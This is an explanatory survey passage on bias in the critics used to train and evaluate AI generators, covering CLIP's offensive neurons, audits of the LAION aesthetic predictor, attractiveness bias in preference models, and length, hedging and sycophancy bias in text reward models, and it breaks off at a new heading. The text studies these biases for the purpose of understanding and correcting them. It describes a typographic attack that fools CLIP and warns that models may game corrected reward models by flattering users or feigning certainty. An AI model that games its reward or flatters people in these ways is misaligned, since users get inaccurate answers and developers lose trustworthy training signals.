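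Other neurons responded to regions of the world, including their buildings, clothing, place names and the faces of the most common ethnic group. Only about 4% of these regional neurons were for Africa, which has about 15% of the world's people. CLIP may still have recognised particular African countries, because a network can also represent something through a combination of neurons. The researchers never found a neuron for San Francisco, for instance, but CLIP often recognised photographs taken there.

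Goh and colleagues trace this kind of knowledge to the captions. A person captioning a photograph of a stadium needs to know the sport and perhaps the players, so a model that matches pictures with captions does better if it learns them too. It also learns prejudices that affect what people write.

Some of CLIP's associations were offensive. One neuron responded to both the Middle East and terrorism, and another linked immigration with Latin America. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, also reported a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI warned that such associations would probably remain in systems built on CLIP, even after further training. This warning is relevant to later critics such as the LAION aesthetic predictor, which starts from CLIP's embeddings.

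Whether an offensive neuron biases the critic's scores depends on how the rest of the model uses it. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron that detects hateful content could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. They also estimated which neurons raised a picture's match with certain phrases. A neuron for Asian culture contributed to "I feel pressured", and a neuron for overweight people contributed to "I feel confident". These estimates concern the score itself, though they use a simplified version of CLIP's calculation.

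Written words could also override what a picture showed. When Goh and colleagues used CLIP to classify a photograph of a chihuahua, "Chihuahua" came first with 17.5%. After they pasted the word "pizza" over the photograph eight times, "pizza" came first with 83.7%. In tests on 1,000 other photographs, adding the word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and adding "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. A generator steered by CLIP could therefore have raised its score by painting the word "nurse" on the picture, without making the person look more like a nurse.

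### Counting the associations

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses counts to test the link between captions and scores, which most of the observations from 2021 did not do. The study examined a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

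People labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words in their captions about three times as often as their share of the pictures would predict, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as often. White and East Asian people appeared with these words 22% less often than expected. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on different data, so these figures can't directly explain its terrorism neuron, but they show how ordinary web captions could produce one.

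Girrbach and colleagues then compared the captions with the models' scores. For words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions used the word, counting only pictures of just women or just men. They also measured how much more closely CLIP matched the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. In their main test, a straight line fitted to the two measures explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on which pictures they used to probe CLIP. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

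This is good support for the caption explanation for gender, but it is still a correlation, because nobody changed the captions and retrained CLIP to see whether its scores changed. The labels could also make the link look stronger than it is, because the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If it labelled a mostly hidden figure in a nurse's uniform as a woman, it may have been relying on the same stereotype as CLIP.

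The comparison by ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people. Fernando and colleagues thought this shortage would make rare subjects hard to score, and it also makes it hard to measure how a critic treats them.

*From Global to Local* (2025) found that social bias in CLIP was "not a uniform phenomenon" and varied with the data used to measure it. A developer therefore can't assume that a published bias figure for CLIP applies to a different set of pictures and prompts.

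*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether associations in the embeddings affect which pictures a model retrieves for a text. Retrieval ranks pictures by how well they match the text, as a dual encoder does when it picks the best of several candidates. The researchers used standard photographs of faces, images chosen for their emotional tone, and neutrally worded sentences. They report strong evidence that the biases carried through to the results, but acknowledge that this doesn't fully establish cause.

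Culture is harder to count than gender, because someone first has to decide what belongs to which culture. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) uses countries as a practical stand-in for cultures and covers areas of life such as festivals and other important dates. It trains a new critic to judge whether a picture is culturally plausible for its prompt, without assuming one correct depiction. A Rousseau-style jungle would probably pass by that standard, since the prompt "Tiger in the Jungle" names no country and the picture does show a tiger in a jungle.

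## Critics trained on people's taste in images

Aesthetic predictors and preference models learn from people who rated pictures or chose between them, whereas CLIP learned from captions that didn't record which pictures their writers liked. Two studies from 2026 examine what else such critics learned. One audits the LAION aesthetic predictor, and the other tests how preference models treat attractive faces.

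### How LAION built its predictor

LAION, a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021, trained its first aesthetic predictor on only 5,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures. Schuhmann found the results encouraging, so he gathered more ratings and trained more complicated networks. He kept a simple linear model because its rankings looked best "in our subjective view", although some of the other networks predicted the ratings slightly better. The predictor therefore reflects his own taste as well as that of the people who rated the pictures.

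LAION ran the predictor over 2.37 billion web images with English captions and published the higher-scoring ones in overlapping sets. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, 600 million scored at least 5, and 625,000 scored at least 6.5. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, learned from the set that scored at least 5, which excluded about three-quarters of the candidates.

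In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor using LAION's set of 1.2 billion images and two art collections. They mostly compared images above and below a score of 6.5, which many researchers treat as the threshold for a high-quality image.

### Words in the captions

For the LAION images, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that describe groups of people. They measured whether each word was unusually common among the top-scoring images with a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

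PMI = log [ P(word and top score) / (P(word) × P(top score)) ]

Here P(word) is the share of captions that contain the word, and P(top score) is the share of images that scored at least 6.5. A PMI of zero means that the word appears among the top scorers as often as it would by chance. About one image in 1,900 scored at least 6.5, so a word found in a million captions would appear with about 520 top-scoring images by chance. A positive PMI means that the word appears among the top scorers more often than it would by chance.

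"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 top-scoring captions. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected. "Gay" or "gays" occurred in 102 top-scoring captions, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "nonbinary" in none. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to be among the top-scoring ones, while those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely to be.

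PMI is relative, so it can be the same despite large differences in absolute numbers. The searches for "white" and for "Latino" and its variants both had a PMI of −0.95, but the first matched 9,617 top-scoring captions and the second matched 26.

Captions that mentioned Asian or African people did better than captions that mentioned Europeans or Caucasians, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of western bias. The predictor may score pictures of Asian and African people more highly. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that people who caption a picture of a white person rarely mention that the person is white. The captions that do say "European" could therefore be an unrepresentative sample.

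The words in captions also don't always describe people. "White" can describe walls and dresses, and "African" may describe an elephant. The captions come from the alternative text on web pages, and many of the 1.2 billion images came from shops and stock-photo agencies. The top-scoring images came more often from sites where artists and photographers show their own work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. If those sites hold more portraits with "woman" in the description, the word would appear more often among top-scoring images even if the predictor scored women no higher than men in otherwise similar pictures. So although the caption counts are good evidence of which images the filter kept, they are much weaker evidence of what in the images raised the score.

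### Scoring a museum

In the second test, which avoids captions, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and 3,284 scored 6 or more. About 97% of those 3,284 came from five of the museum's 19 departments: Asian Art, Photographs, European Paintings, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints. Nothing from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections reached 6.5.

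| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
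| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor judges art by white western tastes. The table partly supports this, but scores also depend heavily on whether the work is flat. Photographs of objects such as vases on a grey background apparently score badly wherever the objects come from. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median score as the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The share of works that reached a score of 6 was more than three times as high for Islamic art as for European sculpture. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, although it is central to the western canon.

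The 177 top-scoring works fit this reading. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs, and most show landscapes or people. Hokusai and Hiroshige, who made woodblock prints of Japanese landscapes, account for 55 of them. Taylor and colleagues attribute the success of the Japanese works to a long western fascination with eastern art. But Hokusai's prints are also flat pictures of mountains and sea, so a predictor that favoured flat landscapes would give them high scores too. Comparing only flat pictures, such as Persian miniatures with European paintings of a similar size and date, would help to separate the two explanations. Taylor and colleagues don't make that comparison in their audit, but they acknowledge that a preference for flat figurative work may explain part of the pattern.

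The explanation may not matter much to anyone whose art the filter removes. If a culture's best-known works are masks, textiles or carved figures, a filter that marks down photographs of objects will exclude most of them. Cut-offs well below 6.5 also remove many images. Only four of the 19 departments have a median score of 5 or more, so the cut-off of 5 used for Stable Diffusion would have removed at least half of the images in each of the other 15.

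### Abstract paintings and Paris streets

WikiArt, the third collection, contains 81,444 images, mostly by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Origin varies much less here than in the museum collection, so the effect of style is easier to see.

Scores differed greatly by genre and painter. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more, while 2,151 of the 4,602 cityscapes did. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that reached 6.5. The images that reached 6.5 include 208 of the 214 by Edouard Cortès and 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city streets. They include only one of Picasso's 762 and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 or Andy Warhol's 107.

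Works by Cortès and Blanchard might distort the figures for cityscapes, since only 539 cityscapes score above 6.5 and the two painters have 376 high-scoring works between them. The low scores for abstract art don't have this problem because they hold across the whole genre.

The predictor seems to give higher scores to conventionally pretty pictures of recognisable things, whether or not they look like photographs. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it would be better described as a measure of photorealism, but their own numbers make that doubtful. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork and blurred outlines, have a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 of Realism. In the museum, European paintings were about seven times as likely as photographs to reach 6.5. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, needed to filter photographs but found that an open-source aesthetic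 model strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained their own on 20,000 newly rated images.

### Tracing the raters

To find out where the predictor's preferences came from, Taylor and colleagues searched the public record of how LAION made it, including code, data files, Discord messages and an unlisted YouTube video in which Schuhmann explained the process. The ratings came from three sources.

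The largest of the three datasets was AVA, a research dataset of 255,530 photographs from an English-language photography competition site, with about 210 votes per photograph. The second was a set of 146,372 AI-generated pictures, rated by 294 AI enthusiasts through a Discord bot. According to its documentation, the raters were probably mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". The third, which Taylor and colleagues had trouble finding, was a set of 26,730 logos and similar images rated by 18 volunteers.

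The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures, which made up about a third of the predictor's training images. Roughly 30% of the training data therefore reflects the taste of about 50 people. Most of the AI-generated pictures had only one rating, but in training a picture with one rating counted as much as a photograph with 200 votes.

The three sources also measured different things. The enthusiasts rated how much they liked a picture, while members of the photography site judged photographs as entries in themed contests. AVA's developers had found that photographs in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower votes, so low votes for a superb photograph of something frightening could have taught the predictor that frightening pictures are bad. They had also found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.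 Because LAION averaged the votes, a photograph that half the voters loved and half hated could get the same score as one that everybody found mediocre.

All this makes it plausible that the predictor's taste came from its raters, and the over-representation of photographs and fantasy art could explain a lot, but this is still an inference. No survey of the photographers exists, so Taylor and colleagues worked out their background from the site's language and from who was online at the time. They didn't train a second predictor on other people's ratings to see whether the scores changed. Some of the preference may also come from CLIP, whose embeddings are the predictor's only input. Taylor and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the predictor reflects the taste of one man, its maker. Schuhmann chose the model and the mix of data by eye, but the millions of votes came from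 the photographers.

### From marks to choices

An aesthetic predictor can be poor at guessing which of two pictures someone will choose for their own prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tested the LAION predictor on such choices in *Pick-a-Pic*. It scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which scores above 50% because of how they counted ties.

Kirstain and colleagues collected people's choices between pictures through PickScore's web app, which they advertised on social media. Users could also declare a tie, and the app replaced each losing picture with a new one. PickScore learned from 583,747 such judgements by 4,375 people. It predicted the users' judgements with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues on the same task. The comparison is a little unfair to the friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had in mind when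 writing their prompts. The researchers noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a prettier picture over one that fitted the prompt better.

PickScore learns a single set of preferences from all these users. But the dataset keeps anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit separate preferences for the 631 most active users.

Xu and colleagues took a more controlled approach for ImageReward. They hired annotators through a professional company, tested them for agreement with the researchers, and gave them a long written guide. In most cases, the guide put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of fit to the prompt. Fidelity mainly meant depicting things correctly, so Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn one horn. The guide also counted a picture of someone eating noodles with their hands as incorrect, so a breach of table manners went into the data as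 the same kind of error as wrong anatomy.

The first model in the HPS series learned from about 25,000 choices by Discord users. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) paid 57 people to make 798,090 choices for the second version, described in *Human Preference Score v2*. They asked the annotators, who had no special training in art, to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" as well as image quality and fit to the prompt. A candidate who did poorly in the hiring test could still get the job by explaining their decisions well, but the choices used to train the critic don't include reasons.

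Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts to remove artists' names and other style words, because 15% of the prompts in their main source named a single artist, Greg Rutkowski. For example, a prompt for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the manner of two named illustrators became a prompt for a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess. The changes made the prompts clearer and fairer to generators that had never seen Rutkowski's work. They also left the style unspecified, so an annotator who preferred an oil painting to a photograph of the same subject was no longer judging whether the style matched the prompt, and the critic could learn that preference as a general one.

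For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues gathered 1.17 million comparisons. They told annotators to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and not just how well the image matched the text. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main collection, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. This removes careless answers, but also pictures that people honestly disagree about. If those pictures tend to be unconventional, as they were on the photography site, HPSv3 will have learned little about how to judge unconventional pictures.

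### Ranking faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, suspected that people asked to choose the better picture of a face often choose the better-looking face. Psychologists have long known of a related "halo effect", in which people credit attractive strangers with good qualities such as kindness or intelligence.

The study recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in every set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

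The main analysis covers only which of the two real faces each participant ranked higher. Both were photographs, so visible generation errors should not explain the choice. Participants tended to favour the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real tendency, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.028). Ratings of trustworthiness showed a similar but less certain pattern, and familiarity made no significant difference.

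These results are better evidence that the habit exists in this group than of how strong it is. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had just ranked it first. Real photographs can also differ in lighting or sharpness. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of their photographs carried CelebA-HQ's "blurry" label, but this rules out only the worst cases.

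### A leaderboard that rewards good looks

Mannering and colleagues then simulated how this habit could affect a public leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which players gain points for a win and lose them for a defeat. One team consisted of the less attractive real face from each set, and the other of the more attractive generated face. Both started at 1500 points. After 10,000 runs based on the participants' rankings, the generated faces led by an average of about 124 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of matches under the usual Elo formula.

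When the researchers reversed the selection and matched more attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points. The gap in average attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points compared with 34 in the first comparison, so a smaller lead is to be expected if attractiveness decides most of the matches. The smaller lead therefore doesn't show that people preferred the generated pictures overall.

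The size of the lead is weak evidence about any existing leaderboard, because users of a real leaderboard ask for many things besides faces, and Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to show the effect. They present the simulation as a demonstration of what could go wrong. A company whose generator makes everyone look like a film star could rise in the rankings without improving anything else.

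### Editing faces to test the critics

To test whether preference models had learned the same tendency, Mannering and colleagues used an image-editing network to change one attribute at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They edited each portrait at four strengths for each of 40 attributes, from "pale skin" to "attractive", which made 16,000 edited faces. They scored each face with seven critics, using the caption "a photo of a face", and calculated the correlation between edit strength and score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose in a perfect straight line as the edit got stronger, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

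"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for four of the five preference models, the exception being ImageReward. The table lists the correlations beside what the annotators had to consider. HPSv2.1 is a revised version of HPS v2.

| Preference model | What annotators had to consider | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic appeal, image quality, fit to the prompt | 0.68 |
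| PickScore | Personal preference | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | Fit to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | 0.30 |

The fifth model, MPS, had a correlation of 0.49. Squaring the correlations shows that, among faces edited for attractiveness, the strength of the edit accounts for about 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores but only 9% in ImageReward's. More detailed captions, written by a language model, generally weakened the relationship, and for ImageReward they removed it.

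Mannering and colleagues think ImageReward may be less affected because its instructions put the least weight on personal taste. This agrees with their ranking study, but ImageReward's guide still reserved the top fidelity mark for pictures that were "beautiful and coordinated". Its annotators also rated every picture on several scales before ranking it, which probably made them slower and more careful. This could also have helped, since slower participants in the ranking study showed less of the bias, though the difference wasn't significant. Another possible reason is that ImageReward started from a network called BLIP, while PickScore and HPS v2 started from versions of CLIP.

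The editing network may have changed more than attractiveness, so Mannering and colleagues repeated part of the test on unedited photographs. They focused on HPSv3 because its training had included real photographs as well as generated pictures. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in both collections. That is weaker than the 0.52 for edited faces, as expected when everything else about the pictures varies too. Attractiveness was also the most useful of CelebA-HQ's 40 labels for predicting the score.

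### A control that was also trained on taste

The other two critics in the test were CLIP and the LAION predictor. Mannering and colleagues included them as controls, on the grounds that neither had learned from human preference data. "Attractive" wasn't among the five strongest attributes for either, and the researchers concluded that the pattern emerges only in critics trained on people's preferences.

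This is reasonable for CLIP, but the LAION predictor did learn from people's preferences, since its training data recorded how much people liked or valued pictures. Its result therefore suggests that training on human taste doesn't always produce a strong preference for attractive faces. The competition photographs covered all sorts of subjects, and their voters would rarely have had to choose between two portraits that differed mainly in the sitter's looks. People comparing two pictures made for the same prompt may face that choice often, and critics could learn to favor attractive faces from those comparisons.

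Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in what the LAION predictor rewarded. The five attributes that correlated most strongly with higher scores were blond hair (0.37), a pointy nose, earrings, arched eyebrows and no moustache. The correlations are modest, but several of these features are more common in pictures of women, which fits the caption counts from the LAION audit. Mannering and colleagues cite that audit as showing that the predictor scores images of women higher. The captions alone can't establish this, but the edited faces make it a bit more believable.

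### When the prompt asks for the opposite

A correlation between attractiveness and score matters more when developers use the score to steer a generator. Mannering and colleagues trained one generator to score highly on HPSv2.1 and another to score highly on PickScore. In both cases, the average attractiveness of the generated faces tended to rise during training, as rated by a separate network trained on people's ratings of real faces. The faces also became younger and more feminine.

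In a third experiment, they kept the generators unchanged and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". Before the adjustment, faces from the generator PixArt-α matched the prompt well, averaging 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjustment, they averaged 0.87. The average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as an input and should give lower scores to pictures that don't match it.

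Most of the biases described so far affect details that the prompt leaves open. Here the user had specified what they wanted, but the critic's bias overrode it. Someone who needs an ordinary-looking villager for a children's book would have the same trouble. Removing visual flaws could account for some of the measured change, if the network that measured attractiveness counted smoother skin and cleaner eyes as beauty. But a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is probably too big to be explained by this alone.

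### Correcting the score

The simplest remedy that Mannering and colleagues tried leaves the critic as it is and corrects its output:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. A fitting procedure chooses β₀ and β₁ to keep the adjusted scores close to the originals while making them depend as little as possible on attractiveness.

Suppose β₀ is −1 and β₁ is 0. A picture with a score of 7.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 6.1, and one with a score of 6.5 and an attractiveness of 0.3 drops to 6.2, so the second picture now ranks higher. β₁ changes every score by the same amount, so it never affects the order.

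Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The other combinations of critic and generator also improved, though some had little to correct. For FLUX.2, a more recent generator, the correlations started between 0.07 and 0.19.

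The method relies on a network that rates people's looks, and that network has its own biases because it learned from particular people's ratings. Developers should also switch the correction off when a prompt explicitly asks for an attractive person. If people tend to choose attractive faces, a critic that ignores attractiveness will probably be slightly worse at predicting their choices, and it may score lower on the usual accuracy tests. A developer who uses the correction has to decide that the critic should not learn some of what annotators prefer.

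The alternative is to change how people make the choices. Mannering and colleagues suggest asking about image quality instead of aesthetic preference, having annotators rate several qualities separately, and experimenting with time limits. In their study, asking about fidelity reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Who rated, and what they were asked

The two studies trace bias to different causes, so they point to different remedies. If the LAION predictor undervalues masks and abstract paintings because its raters were mostly western photographers and AI enthusiasts, ratings from other people should change its scores. More varied raters may do little to reduce the bias toward good-looking faces. If most people tend to mistake a good-looking face for a good picture, a larger panel will only measure the same tendency more precisely, and rewording the question put to raters is more promising.

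The two causes, the question asked and the people who answered it, also overlap. Part of the LAION predictor's trouble was the question, since the predictor treated votes in themed contests as ratings of how much people liked a picture. People in different places may disagree about which faces are attractive, so who the raters are could matter for preference models too. Forty-seven people from one recruitment site are too few to find out. A better test would show the same pictures to panels in several countries, giving half of each panel the fidelity wording and the other half the aesthetic wording.

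## Reward models and judges for text

A reward model for text usually starts as a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network converts text into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, which plays the same role as a picture's embedding. To make a critic, developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a scoring layer, which reduces the representation of a whole request and answer to one number, using the same kind of weighted sum as the LAION aesthetic predictor. They then train the model on people's choices.

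A reward model for text starts as a language model trained on far more text than any set of preference data contains. Some of the associations it learned from that text remain after the training on preferences.

### Love and freedom

An earlier study compared two critics that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. Each critic scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The critic built on Gemma, Google's open language model, gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

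In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading critics, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Each critic scored one-word answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. The words came from a psychological dictionary that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") from communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). Psychologists had used the same distinction to study recommendation letters and found that the letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men.

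When scoring answers to a question about the best thing, the Llama critics ranked agency words higher than the Gemma critics did, and the Gemma critics ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. The Llama critics still gave high scores to communion words. On average, their ten top-scoring words included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma critics' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

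The reversal matters because a critic that simply favoured familiar words would score them highly whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. The difference between the two families reversed as expected for words about care, but for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity it went the same way on both questions. Those words may score well for reasons that have little to do with values.

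The ten critics also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two critics narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that closing most of the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, a critic built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, remained different from the other two. These experiments are the best evidence that the base model causes the difference, since nothing else varied. However, they tested only one-word answers, and almost all real answers are longer.

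The same leaning was already present in the language models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to each word as an answer, using the logarithm of the ratio between them:

log ratio = ln (Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the log ratio is ln 4, or about 1.39. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through training. Very rare words distort the comparison. A word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model is likely to use it. Christian and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.35 and the rare word a score close to zero. A higher score means that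 Llama favours the word more strongly relative to Gemma. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### Critics without a scoring layer

A log ratio of this kind can also serve as a critic. Many developers train a language model directly on people's choices, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and never build a separate reward model. The trained model still provides a score for any answer, which depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

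score = β ln (probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this an implicit reward model, and they call one with a scoring layer an explicit reward model. Developers can build both from the same language model, data and training rule, but earlier studies found that the implicit kind often ranks new answers less accurately.

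Razin and colleagues trace this to how each kind handles wording. A language model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose people prefer "Yes, I agree" to "No, I don't". Training an implicit critic on this preference makes "Yes" more probable as the first word. Because the probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1, "Absolutely" may become less probable, and an answer that begins with it may score lower even though it means the same thing. In an explicit critic, the scoring layer receives only the hidden representation, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other.

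To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit critics to score agreement higher. Both kinds did so perfectly on the original replies. On paraphrases, the explicit critics were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit critics almost always scored paraphrased disagreement higher than paraphrased agreement.

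Results on ordinary preference data were much less extreme. The table gives the average accuracy of critics that Razin and colleagues built on six language models and trained on general chat.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit critics were more accurate on the reworded answers, but they also lost more accuracy, 8.7 points against 4.4, so this experiment gives only weak support to the idea that implicit critics are more sensitive to wording. A second experiment, with critics trained on maths, supports it better. Both kinds scored about 97% on problems similar to those they were trained on, but on a different set of maths problems the explicit critics scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues don't fully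 explain why the implicit critics did better on maths and code after training on chat.

Researchers have ruled out a popular explanation for the gap between implicit and explicit critics, which is that an implicit critic has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit critic to check routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit critic, but couldn't produce any.

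### Five biases in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five explicit critics for biases, most of which developers have known about for years. Four of the critics were recent, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

They also tried a simple correction. For each bias, they collected pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. Subtracting the average representation of the answers without the feature from the average of those with it gives a direction, p, which they scaled to length 1. The correction removes the part of each new representation h that lies along that direction:

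corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected representation is (0, 4). With scoring weights of (2, 1), the score falls from 10 to 4 and no longer depends on h's first number. The correction works well if the bias lies along a single direction and the critic doesn't need that direction for anything else.

Fein and colleagues measured length bias using school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. The DeBERTa critic gave the padded answers higher scores than the shorter correct ones. Several of the newer critics gave them lower scores, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias toward long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

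All five critics also gave hedged answers lower scores. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%, and a wrong answer scored higher without the hedge. The third bias was that an answer's position in a multiple-choice list affected its score.

The correction reduced all three biases, although its effect on order bias was significant in only three critics. In the DeBERTa critic, the correlation between length and score on new data fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and at least 69.3% after each of them. But the strength of the correction has to be chosen carefully. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence rating that each critic favoured for an answer and whether the answer was correct. Full correction raised this correlation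 from 0.18 to 0.39 in one critic but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which had probably been using the removed direction for something useful.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a critic answered correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The critics favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Correcting for agreement made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also less likely to accept right ones. Users are often right, so a critic can't simply ignore agreement.

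The fifth bias was for or against the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was according to one language model, compared with a panel of others. An answer that is unusually probable for Gemma, for example, reads more like Gemma's own writing. They then checked whether this likeness correlated with the critics' scores. Across ten language models, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each critic had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple correction can't remove this bias because style is mixed up with content.

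Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), by several of the same researchers, warns that when a language model can no longer raise its score by writing longer answers, it may learn to flatter the user or sound more certain instead. This can happen even when the correction works as intended.

Most of these tests depend on questions with a known answer, but there is no such standard for deciding whether another 300 words in a short story are padding.

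### When the choice is a dialect

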